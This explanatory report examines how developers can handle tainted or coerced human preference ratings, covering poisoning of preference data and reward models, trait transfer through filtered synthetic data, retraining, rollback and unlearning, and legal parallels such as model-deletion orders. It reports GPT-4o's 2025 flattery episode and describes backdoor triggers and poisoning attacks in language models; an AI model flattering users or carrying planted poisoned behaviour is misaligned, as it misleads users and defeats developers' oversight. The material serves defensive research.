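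| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

In reinforcement learning, flipping 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect by itself. Combined with poisoned refusals, it produced the harmful behaviour in the larger models, but never in the smallest. A developer that tested each batch of data separately could have approved both.

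Sanderson and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that clean preference training deactivates the earlier poison without eliminating it. In these experiments, the poisoned preference data replaced the clean data instead of following it, so they don't show poison coming back after clean training had suppressed it. In another experiment, with Llama-3 8B, they did put a clean stage between two poisoned ones. The later poison failed to revive the earlier one, which is fairly good evidence that clean training weakens the earlier poison.

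It is weaker evidence about tainted ratings, because the earlier poison was in the example answers. When the team poisoned the DPO preferences instead, the behaviour lasted through the reinforcement learning that followed. But the team had also poisoned the reward model in that run, so it is unclear whether clean training would have removed the effect. The attacks also used a trigger phrase, which raters can't normally add to prompts.

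A developer that relies on attenuation should therefore do more than check that the bad behaviour has stopped. It could take a copy of the model and a copy of one that was never trained on the tainted data, and train both on a little data that encourages the behaviour. If the exposed copy learns the behaviour noticeably faster, some of the taint remains, and the developer should keep similar data out of later training or go back to a cleaner version of the model.

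### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can read synthetic data and remove anything suspicious, but a model trained on what remains may still pick up traits from the model that generated it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers in the right format, then trained another copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

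Harmful traits passed on in the same way. One teacher model had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Its student gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect depended on the two models sharing a starting point. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass the trait to Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began from the same initial parameters, did influence each other. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without training on them, also had no effect. The trait seems to spread because training changes many parameters at once, so a student that starts from the teacher's parameters and learns to imitate its numbers also shifts toward the teacher on other subjects. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training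 step.

Filtering synthetic data is therefore weak evidence that the bias has diminished if the successor starts from the same base model as the tainted policy. Starting from a different base model is much stronger evidence, but only that the bias hasn't passed through this hidden route. The 400 hotel recommendations in the earlier example would teach any model to recommend the chain, because the bias is in the text itself. A developer that wants to keep the bias out of the successor needs to filter the content and change the base model, or generate the data with an untainted model.

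In these experiments, the teacher got its trait from a prompt or from training on chosen examples. A few bribed ratings would probably change a policy much less, and it is unclear how much of that smaller change would pass to a student.

### From one bad label to everything a rater or vendor supplied

One proven bad label can also cast doubt on others. Massachusetts courts dealt with a similar problem on a huge scale after 2012, when investigators found that Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston, had reported test results without doing the tests. She had identified some samples just by looking at them, and had tampered with others to get the result she had reported. She pleaded guilty in 2013. Many of her results were probably correct, but nobody could tell which ones.

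In *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), Massachusetts's highest court ruled that defendants did not have to prove that the chemist Annie Dookhan had mishandled their own samples. If she had signed the certificate as one of the chemists on the case, judges had to presume serious misconduct. Defendants who had pleaded guilty still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have gone to trial had they known about her. Arguing this separately in more than 20,000 cases would have taken years and more defence lawyers than the state had.

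Defendants then asked the court to dismiss all the remaining cases at once. The court refused in *Bridgeman v. District Attorney* (2017), but gave prosecutors 90 days to list the convictions they wanted to keep and could prove again without her work. Prosecutors gave up more than 21,000 cases and kept a few hundred, so making them justify each case they kept had nearly the same result as a mass dismissal.

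Developers can reverse the burden of proof in the same way. Once an investigation shows that a rater repeatedly cheated, the developer should presume that all of that rater's work is tainted, and anyone who wants to keep part of it should have to justify doing so. They might use work logs, for example, to show that the rater began copying from a chatbot only in March. One careless or mistaken label isn't enough to create this presumption, since every honest rater makes such errors.

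Case-by-case proof makes even less sense for labels than for convictions. To check a comparison, the developer must pay a trusted rater to judge it again, which costs as much as replacing it. After checking all 800, the developer would have 800 clean labels and wouldn't need the old ones. Checking saves money only if the developer checks a sample and uses the result to decide whether to keep the rest.

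A developer needs evidence about a vendor before extending the presumption to all of its raters. Suppose one of the vendor's 1,000 raters cheated, and the developer investigates 60 others at random. If it finds no other cheaters, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the raters cheat, provided its checks reliably detect cheating. It should then exclude only the original rater's work. If it finds 12 cheaters, the true share is probably between 12% and 32%, and the vendor should have to show which raters' work is sound.

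Another Massachusetts chemist, Sonja Farak, stole and used drugs at a laboratory in Amherst. In 2018 the same court also threw out convictions based on drugs tested there during her last four years, whichever chemist had signed the certificate. It had reason to doubt the whole laboratory, and prosecutors had made matters worse by withholding evidence about her. A vendor would justify the same treatment if it shared test answers among its raters or hid earlier cheating from the developer, but not if it caught a cheat and reported it promptly.

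Sideways exclusion also harms honest people more than excluding one rater does. If a vendor supplied most of the raters from one country, the developer should recruit replacements from that country before training again.

### Keeping tainted ratings to catch cheats

Excluding ratings from training doesn't require destroying them. In *Brown*, the Court repeated that the exclusionary rule had never barred illegally seized evidence from every proceeding or against every person. *Harris v. New York* (1971) is a well-known example of a limited use. Prosecutors charged Viven Harris with selling heroin to an undercover officer. Police had questioned him without fully warning him of his rights, so the prosecution couldn't use his answers to prove the charge. But after he testified that he had sold the officer baking powder, the prosecutor confronted him with his contradictory answers, and the Supreme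 Court held that this was allowed.

The jury could consider the statement only in judging whether to believe Harris. A developer could similarly store confirmed cheats' ratings separately and use them only to train and test cheating detectors, which need examples of cheating. If a detector flags 160 of 200 confirmed cheats, the developer can estimate that it catches about 80% of similar cheats, give or take 6 percentage points. The developer also needs a set of honest raters to measure how many the detector wrongly flags.

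The word "similar" is an important limit, because the stored ratings come only from cheats who were caught. If reviewers caught most of them because they rated too quickly, the detector will learn to flag fast ratings and will miss people who copy a chatbot's choice but wait before submitting it. The developer should add ratings from people it has paid to cheat in various ways. These ratings would also show how well the detector handles methods nobody has caught yet.

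A detector trained on tainted ratings is also a model derived from them. It can affect the policy indirectly, because its output determines whose ratings are used in training. If most of the raters confirmed to have cheated came from one country, the detector may learn to flag everyone from that country. The developer should check how often it wrongly flags honest raters in each group, and have a person review its flags before excluding anyone's work.

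Jurors may struggle to consider a statement for one purpose and ignore it for another, but a developer can enforce such a limit on stored ratings by blocking its training systems from accessing them and logging every use. It should also label the ratings clearly, since someone who finds thousands of human preferences a year later could easily mistake them for ordinary training data.

Coerced ratings don't belong in this store. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to allow even the limited use it had permitted in *Harris* for involuntary statements that police had obtained from a badly wounded man in hospital. Honest judgements made under threat would also be useless for training a cheating detector. The developer may still need to keep a record of who did the work and when, so that the raters can prove what the vendor owes them.

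## Retraining, rolling back and unlearning

After a developer decides which ratings to exclude, it still has to deal with the models trained on them. It can refit the reward model, repeat later training from a saved copy, restore an earlier release, or edit the finished model.

### Where each remedy starts

Suppose a developer trains a model in three rounds, collecting new ratings for each, and later learns that a rater cheated in round two. The fix that takes the least compute is to refit the reward model without that rater's labels. But users interact with the policy, which doesn't change until the developer trains it again.

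The developer changes the policy by returning to the checkpoint (saved copy) from the end of round one and repeating reinforcement learning with the clean reward model. It must then repeat round three, because that round started from a policy that had learned from the cheat. The honest labels from round three are still usable, although the tainted policy wrote the answers and both answers in a pair may share a fault. A developer that uses DPO has no reward model to refit, so it repeats DPO from the same checkpoint.

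Rolling back to an earlier release is the fastest remedy because it needs no training. But it undoes every other improvement since that release, and it doesn't help if the earlier release was also trained on tainted ratings. Editing the finished model keeps those improvements and doesn't need a clean checkpoint, but it is the least reliable option.

| Remedy | Starting point | Records needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
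| Refit the reward model | The full set of ratings | Rater's identity on every label |
| Repeat reinforcement learning | Last checkpoint before the tainted ratings | Rater identities, checkpoints, order and settings of training |
| Return to an earlier release | A stored release | Which ratings each release used |
| Edit the finished model | The current model | The tainted labels themselves |

A preference record contains only a prompt and two answers, so the developer has to add the rater, vendor, date and the model that wrote the answers. A developer that mixes several vendors' batches without recording where each label came from may never be able to separate them. These added fields need very little storage. An eight-byte rater code on each of 100,000 labels takes up less than a megabyte. Checkpoints are bigger, at about 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters stored at two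 bytes each, but storing them is still cheap compared with training the model.

Most editing methods need the tainted labels as input, so a developer should keep those labels until it has repaired the model.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The model also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

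OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' votes score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the votes have 10% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.7 points higher overall (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2), but if they have 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

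OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery before release and launched the update. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied largely on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

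OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block future releases over behaviour problems even if user trials went well. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

This approach discounts the votes rather than excluding them. OpenAI didn't mention deleting any votes in either statement. Discounting seems the right choice, because most of the voters were presumably honest and their votes contained useful information about bad answers. Restoring the old model stopped the immediate harm, but the votes could have caused the same problem in the next update if OpenAI had left their weight unchanged.

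### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) set a strict standard, under which training on a record and then removing it must produce the same distribution of models as never training on it. They compare distributions because the resulting model varies by chance from one training run to the next.

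Retraining without the record meets this standard, and is called exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning modifies the existing model to get close to the same result with much less computing. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a common definition of "close". For any set R of possible models:

P(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(edited model is in R) + δ

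The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, editing the model gives every outcome the same probability as retraining it. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than the other. Many methods used on large models have no such guarantee.

Triantafillou and colleagues also argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different aims. One, which they call untraining, is to remove the influence of particular records. The other is to remove the whole behaviour those records represent, including what the model learned about it from records nobody has identified.

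The right aim depends on why the developer is excluding the ratings. A developer excluding accurate but coerced ratings on grounds of integrity wants untraining, which may barely change the model because honest raters taught it the same preferences. If the developer has caught only three members of a larger bribery ring, untraining isn't enough, because the other members' labels still favour the sponsor.

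Ratings usually come in near the end of training, so a developer with a checkpoint saved before they were used can remove them exactly by repeating only the later stages. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a paper on stopping models from inventing names of software packages, calls exact unlearning intractable at scale because it requires full retraining. That is a serious obstacle when the data to be removed is text from the start of training.

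### Sharded training

Developers can also organise training in advance so that removing data later takes less computation. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, in which the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs. Each record affects only one model, so only that model needs retraining if the record has to be removed. The developer also adds each shard's data in slices and saves the model before each new slice.

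Suppose 40 raters each supply 800 comparisons, or 32,000 in total. The developer trains ten reward models, each on comparisons from a different group of four raters, and averages their scores. If one rater turns out to have cheated, the developer retrains one model on the other three raters' 2,400 comparisons. With a single reward model, it would have to retrain on 31,200, or 13 times as many.

Dividing the data into slices saves more retraining. If each rater's work is one slice and the developer trains the model on the slices once, in order, then removing a cheat's slice means repeating only the slices that came after it. That is 1,200 comparisons on average, and none if the cheat's slice was last, so it makes sense to put the work of new or less trusted raters at the end.

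The saving depends on keeping each rater's labels together. If the developer had spread the cheat's 800 labels across the models at random, all ten would need retraining. The saving also shrinks as more raters cheat. If ten of the 40 cheated, about seven of the ten models would need retraining on average.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. Removing data was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster for photos of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image dataset, it was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a trained model cut that loss to about 2 points. This is encouraging for reward models, because developers usually build them from trained language models.

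Sharding is less useful for the policy. Running ten large language models to answer every request would be very expensive, so a developer would probably train one policy on the averaged scores. The developer would then have to repeat that training after removing anyone's ratings.

### Tracing a behaviour to its labels

Sometimes a developer notices bad behaviour before it knows whose ratings caused it. Influence estimates can help narrow the search. The influence of a record is:

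P(behaviour after training with the record) − P(behaviour after training without it)

Measuring this directly for 40 raters would require training at least one extra model per rater, and usually several. Developers can estimate it with less computation by using gradients. A gradient lists, for each of the model's parameters, how much a quantity changes when that parameter increases slightly. If training on a record moves the parameters in a direction that makes the behaviour more likely, the record probably contributed to it.

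Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient for recommending a sponsor's hotel is (2, 1). If training on a record moves the parameters by (1, 0.5), the record scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, so it encourages the recommendation. A record that moves them by (−0.5, 1) scores zero. The developer can add up each rater's scores and investigate the raters with the highest totals.

These estimates can badly understate the effect of removing a group of labels. In the earlier example, 400 hostile labels reduced answer A's share of 1,000 votes to 45%. Removing one hostile label raises that share by only 0.045 percentage points. Multiplying by 400 gives an estimated gain of 18 points for removing them all, but the actual gain is 30 points because each removal has a larger effect as the total shrinks.

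A high score also doesn't prove misconduct, since an honest rater with unusual views can have a lot of influence.

Removing a bad record doesn't always help, either. In *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) derived a gradient estimate of how unlearning an unwanted example would affect a model's alignment with human preferences. They then had Llama 2 unlearn random groups of 32 such examples. Unlearning some groups improved its alignment, while unlearning others made it worse.

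### Unlearning in the reward model first

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, combined tracing and unlearning in a method designed for preference data. They apply it after ordinary RLHF, in four steps:

1. The policy answers 500 prompts, and a separate reward model scores the answers. People judge a sample of 50 to decide which scores count as unsatisfactory.
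2. For each unsatisfactory answer, an algorithm looks for the comparisons that led to it. It represents each comparison by the difference between the reward model's internal features for the preferred and rejected answers. Starting with the closest match, it adds comparisons until a weighted average of them reproduces the features of the bad answer, or comes as near as the data allows.
3. The reward model unlearns those comparisons by training in reverse, which lowers the probability it gives to the recorded choices.
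4. The policy trains on the new reward model's scores, but only for the prompts it had answered badly. A KL penalty keeps its answers to the other prompts close to what they were.

The method starts with the reward model because a policy writes single answers, so it can't directly unlearn a comparison between two. The algorithm picked out only about 2% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. GPT-4 then judged how often each policy's answers to new prompts beat those of the model from before RLHF. With the most common reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, the win rates were:

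| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | After unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue, OPT 1.3B | 68.0% | 78.5% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 67.5% | 76.5% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 68.4% | 72.5% |

Liu and colleagues' results for OPT 1.3B suggest that most answers improved over ordinary RLHF, even on prompts the policy had already answered well. The new answers won 79.1% of the time on prompts it had answered badly, which made up 29.4% of the total, and 70.8% of the time overall. That implies a win rate of about 67% on the remaining prompts. The researchers had suspected slight harm on those prompts because the improvement was smaller across all 500 prompts than on the badly answered ones.

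These results show that the method improves models, which is what the reliability principle requires. The main tests didn't compare the result with a model retrained without the labels, so they don't show that the method removes the labels' influence. The algorithm also selects labels for their effects, regardless of their history. One of the team's examples of misleading data is reasonable advice about casual clothes, which could mislead a model asked what to wear to a job interview.

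A developer that already knows which raters were compromised could skip the search and unlearn their labels directly by training on them in reverse, but this is risky when some of those labels are right. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, reverse training pushes the gap down with a gradient of 0.12. The gradient grows to 0.5 when the gap reaches zero and 0.88 when it reaches −2, so the push keeps getting stronger after the preference has flipped. Retraining would instead leave the gap at the value learned from the honest labels. Reverse training needs a stopping point, and there is no obvious way to find the right one without a retrained model for comparison.

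### How well approximate methods remove bad data

The strongest evidence against approximate unlearning comes from Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They poisoned a small part of the training data, usually 1.5%, for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model they trained on film reviews. They then tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned records and could use up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. None matched retraining across the different attacks.

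In one test, poisoned images reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 82%. Retraining without them gave 89%, and continuing to train on the clean data brought accuracy back to 88%. Reverse training on the poisoned images cut accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among the ten categories. Continued clean training usually failed against attacks on particular images, even when overall accuracy looked fine.

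Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned data moves a model further than ordinary data does, and in directions that clean data hardly affects. Experiments with simpler models supported both ideas. If the same is true of ratings, it may help explain why honest votes on other subjects did so little to counteract the votes for the imaginary wag.

Developers usually won't have a complete list of tainted records. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. In one experiment, they put a small white patch on 1% of the training images and gave all of those images the same false label, so the model learned to give that label to anything with the patch. Retraining didn't help if the developer had found less than 80% of the altered images, because the rest were enough to sustain the behaviour.

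One approximate method, selective synaptic dampening, did much better. It shrinks the parameters that matter far more for the flagged records than for the rest of the data. It largely removed the effect of the patch even when only 10% of the altered images had been identified. However, it also reduced accuracy on other images, by about 9 percentage points on one dataset.

Another experiment changed only labels, which is closer to what raters can do. The team swapped the labels on half of the images in two similar categories, such as cats and dogs. Dampening failed completely here, probably because no small set of parameters caused the confusion. Retraining improved the model steadily as the developer found more of the swapped labels.

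The vote counts also suggest that the result improves gradually as the developer removes hostile labels. If the developer finds and removes 100 of the 400 hostile labels, answer A's share rises from 45% to 50%. Removing 200 raises it to 56%, and removing 320 raises it to 66%, still short of the 75% that honest raters would give. An incomplete investigation can therefore be worthwhile when raters changed only labels, but it might achieve nothing against a planted trigger.

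Goel and colleagues also tested the patch attack on medical scans with only two possible labels. A method that pushes the model away from the recorded label worked well even when few of the bad records had been identified, because if one of two labels is wrong, the other must be right. A preference also has only two possible labels, so using this method on preferences would have much the same effect as reversing a saboteur's labels. It would do harm if the rater had copied from a chatbot that was usually right.

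Work from 2026 hasn't overturned these findings. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) accepts that retraining is no longer the ideal standard when manipulated records may remain undetected. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that studies keep finding that current unlearning techniques are fragile.

### Checking that unlearning worked

A common check on unlearning is a membership inference test, which is used to estimate whether a model was trained on a record, based on whether it fits that record unusually well. Most of the eight methods did well on a standard version of this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive test. They added faint random noise to some training examples, kept a copy of the noise, and checked whether the model still showed traces of it after unlearning. No method had fully removed the examples' influence, so an auditor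 who used only the standard test would have passed methods that had failed.

Even a perfect membership test would not show whether a model has lost the unwanted behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model can show no sign of having trained on the listed records and still have the behaviour they represent, because it learned that behaviour from other records too. In experiments they describe, models stopped producing the exact text they were meant to forget but still paraphrased it. A developer that wants to remove a hotel chain's influence should therefore test many kinds of travel question, not only the prompts in the bribed rater's records.

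An unlearning method that works on one model may also fail on another trained on the same data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models in four stages, one of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. They tried that stage in each of the four positions, then applied the same unlearning procedure to the refusals. The effect of unlearning on maths accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

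They also proved, for a simple linear model, that reverse training multiplies the differences caused by training order. If a difference grows by 10% at each step, it is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. Two models with different histories therefore can't both match the same retrained model afterwards. The proof covers reverse training that uses only the records to be forgotten, so methods that also use the remaining data might avoid the problem.

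Models were generally slowest to unlearn whatever they had learned last. Preference training often comes late, so its ratings are likely to be harder to edit out, and a checkpoint from just before that training is especially valuable.

A developer could test its unlearning method by training a private copy of the model on harmless, made-up labels and then trying to unlearn them. The labels might come from an invented rater who always prefers answers that mention a fictional brand of tea. If the copy still mentions the tea more often than a model never trained on the labels, the method isn't good enough. Nobody appears to have tried this with ratings, and passing the test wouldn't prove that the method can remove subtler preferences.

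An outside auditor can't tell from the final parameters whether the developer retrained the model without the compromised feedback. Bourtoule and colleagues note that training on the same data can produce different parameters, and training on different data can produce the same ones. The auditor therefore needs to see the training logs, the list of excluded records, and the checkpoint from which the developer restarted training.

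### Choosing a remedy

If the developer knows which raters were compromised and has a checkpoint from before it used their ratings, it should refit the reward model without their labels and repeat the later training. If the current model is doing harm, the developer can return to an earlier release while it retrains.

When the developer knows that the model behaves badly but not why, it should roll back first, as OpenAI did. It can then use influence estimates to decide which raters to investigate. Training the next version on the same ratings before finding the cause could bring the problem back.

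A developer that has found only some members of a hostile group should exclude those members' labels and have trusted raters relabel the affected topics. The new labels show how much the remaining hostile labels still distort the results, and help outweigh them. If the group could also alter prompts, a partial clean-up may do nothing, and it is safer to discard every batch the group could have touched.

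Some developers will know that a vendor's ratings were bad but have no record of which labels came from that vendor, so they can't exclude them. They could buy a new set of ratings and repeat preference training from an earlier checkpoint, or keep the old set and correct the behaviour directly. Without a checkpoint, approximate unlearning or further training on corrected examples may reduce the harm until the next model is ready, provided the developer checks the result on the affected topics.

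Accurate but coerced ratings leave no bad behaviour to correct, so behavioural tests can't show whether the developer has removed their influence from the model. Only retraining without them gives good assurance of that. Retraining may not be worth the expense if the model works well, but a developer that recorded who supplied the ratings can at least keep them out of the next model.

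## Proportionality: when removal is worth its cost

Whether a developer should pay to retrain a working model is a question of proportion. Nobody seems to have settled it for models trained on compromised ratings. The closest legal parallel is model deletion, or algorithmic disgorgement, in which a regulator orders a company to destroy models built on unlawfully obtained data. An American regulator has been issuing such orders since 2019, and lawyers disagree about when they go too far.

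### Orders to destroy a model

The first order concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The firm told users of its Facebook app that it wouldn't collect identifiable information, then collected their user IDs and data about their friends. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) puts the number of people affected at over 50 million. The firm used the data to train algorithms that targeted advertisements.

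In November 2019 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the firm to delete the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came from it "in whole or in part". The firm had shut down the year before, so losing its algorithms probably did it little harm.

There was more to take away in the 2021 case against the photo storage company Everalbum. Its app grouped photos by the faces in them. The company implied that it used face recognition only for people who had turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default, and until April 2019 most users could not turn it off. Everalbum also used users' photos to train face recognition software for business customers. The order covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with the users' data (quoted in Wilf-Townsend, 2025, *The Deletion Remedy*).

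Later settlements with the weight-loss company WW, the camera maker Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had similar terms. But in 2023 the FTC let Amazon keep voice recognition models trained on children's recordings that the company had wrongly retained. The order only barred Amazon from using recordings it was required to delete in future models. This leniency was odd, since the FTC said Amazon had repeatedly discovered that it wasn't deleting data as customers had asked, and hadn't fixed the problem.

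Nearly all the deletion orders came from settlements, and Cambridge Analytica didn't contest its order. No court had ruled on the remedy when Wilf-Townsend wrote, so its legal limits were still unclear.

### Why fines and data deletion fall short

Before 2019, regulators relied on fines and deleting data. Goland (2024), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, quotes Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, who called the move to deleting models an "important course correction". Chopra had dissented from a 2019 settlement with Google over children's data on YouTube, partly because the fine let Google keep an algorithm that the data had improved.

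A company that takes data unlawfully usually wants to train a model with it. Deleting the data after training still leaves the company with the model, which can also help train the next one. A fine has to be very large to offset this benefit. If the model earns $10 million a year and the fine is $15 million, the company is ahead after 18 months and still has an incentive to keep using the model.

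Wilf-Townsend accepts that a large enough fine could deter as well as deletion does. But regulators struggle to calculate the right amount, especially when the harm is a loss of privacy that has no price. Deletion avoids the calculation and stops any harm the model is still causing.

The FTC also had a more practical reason to promote model deletion. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency couldn't use one of its main powers to make companies hand over their profits. Margot Kaminski, reviewing both articles for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that commissioners may have promoted deletion as a replacement. If so, deletion's popularity partly reflects what the FTC was still allowed to do, which makes it weaker evidence that deletion is the best remedy.

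The argument about benefits applies to coerced ratings, much as it did to the copied papers in *Silverthorne*. Lee compares deletion with the exclusionary rule and the fruit of the poisonous tree doctrine, because each takes something from the wrongdoer without giving it to the victim. This is a weakness of deletion when the victim is a rater with unpaid wages.

### The "no bad bytes" objection

Wilf-Townsend's main criticism is of the words "in whole or in part". He calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful item in the training data is enough to require deleting the model. The rule applies regardless of whether the company knew about the item, whether the item affected the model, or how much the model is worth.

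His example is the complete works of Shakespeare, about 1.18 million tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of the data. If using the plays had been unlawful, the FTC's wording would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, including its ability to write code. Ordinary disgorgement would take only the profit from the unlawful use.

A penalty this large could discourage people from building useful models. It would also give anyone with a small claim enormous bargaining power, because a developer might pay millions to avoid a slight risk of losing its main product. Regulators may use that power sparingly, but private litigants have less reason to. The New York Times asked for the destruction of GPT models in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI.

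Instead, Wilf-Townsend wants judges to begin with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, as was probably true of Cambridge Analytica, deletion is usually appropriate. If not, the judge should consider:

- Culpability: whether the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, or took reasonable care.
- The balance of hardships: what deletion would cost the company, what the model's survival would cost the victim, and how either would affect everyone else.
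- Narrower alternatives: whether further training, filters, unlearning or a compulsory licence fee would deal with the harm.

He compares the second factor to disputes over a building that extends a little onto a neighbour's land. Courts often let the building stand and make the builder pay for the land if the intrusion is small, removal would be very expensive and the builder didn't know about the intrusion. They still favour the neighbour in closer cases, because the builder broke the law.

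Kaminski objects that valuing the data could require the difficult calculations that deletion was supposed to avoid. That seems right for borderline cases, but a judge doesn't need a precise figure to see that one novel contributes little to GPT-4.

### Applying the test to ratings

For ratings, the first step of this test can give the wrong answer. Bought labels often make a model worse, so none of its value comes from them. A judge who looked only at value would then always let the developer keep the model, even if 400 hostile labels among 100,000 had reversed what it recommends. The balance of hardships in Wilf-Townsend's test can still account for this harm, but a developer dealing with misleading ratings should consider the harm first.

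Coerced ratings add value, and the wrongful part of the gain may be easy to estimate. Suppose a developer paid 40 cents each for 100,000 comparisons that would have cost $1 each from willing raters. It saved $60,000. A remedy aimed at this gain would make the developer pay that amount, preferably to the raters, and would leave a model worth millions intact.

That would be too little to deter a developer that expected to get away with it. If outsiders discover only one case in five, the payment has to be $300,000 before the cheap ratings stop saving the developer money on average. That is still far less than the cost of most large models. Wilf-Townsend accepts this kind of multiplier but points out that it still ties the penalty to the harm, which "no bad bytes" doesn't.

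Deletion would also destroy less when the tainted data is ratings. The FTC's wording covers models derived from the data, and a checkpoint from before preference training doesn't derive from the ratings, unless an earlier tainted model wrote some of its training text. Wilf-Townsend cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million. A developer might have to spend a similar sum again if it had no earlier checkpoint, but perhaps only a small fraction of that if it had kept one.

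### Matching the remedy to the harm

Lee argues that the FTC has been developing two remedies that work the same way. One responds to how a company made a model and takes away what the company gained by breaking the law. The other responds to what the model does to people and is closer to a product recall.

The difference matters because a recall doesn't depend on fault. Lee gives the example of Takata airbags, which car makers began recalling before anyone knew why they were rupturing. A recall does require a pattern of failures. It can be as mild as a warning label or a small repair, and sellers have to withdraw a product only if nothing less will make it safe.

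Developers should use the recall approach when ratings make a model's output inaccurate. If a model recommends hotels because their owner bribed raters, its users need accurate recommendations, and it doesn't matter to them whether the developer was careless or how it fixes the model.

Accurate ratings obtained by threats are the reverse case. The model has no defect to repair, so a filter or a warning label would be pointless. Better safety tests would not address the wrong done to the raters either. The remedy should take away the developer's gain and compensate the raters.

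According to Kaminski's review, Lee also thinks that deletion often misses the wrongdoer and hurts innocent businesses that built products on the model. With ratings, the vendor may be the one who threatened people, and a refund clause would affect it more directly than deleting the developer's model would. But if the developer chose that vendor because it was suspiciously cheap, the developer is also a wrongdoer, and Lee's objection is much weaker.

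### OkCupid, Clarifai and the FTC's retreat

A 2026 settlement shows how easily the company that benefits can avoid an order. In 2014 the founder of Clarifai, a face recognition company, asked the dating site OkCupid for data. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The FTC alleged that OkCupid handed over nearly three million users' photos, with location and other information, without telling the users or restricting what Clarifai could do with them. OkCupid had promised in its privacy policy not to share data this way. The FTC also accused OkCupid and its affiliate Match of concealing this and trying to obstruct the investigation.

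The settlement, announced on March 30, 2026, bars the two companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. It doesn't require anyone to pay or delete anything. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) adds that the settlement sets up no compliance programme, unlike many of the FTC's earlier privacy orders.

Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them. The company certified this to the FTC on April 7, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, which relies on reporting by Reuters. The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who had asked about the data, called the deletion "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less.

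Clarifai acted only after a federal investigation and questions from Congress, so its case doesn't prove that companies will delete models without an order. It had held the photos for about 12 years and didn't say how long it had used the models. By 2026 the models may have been worth very little, and deleting them didn't take back whatever Clarifai had already earned from them.

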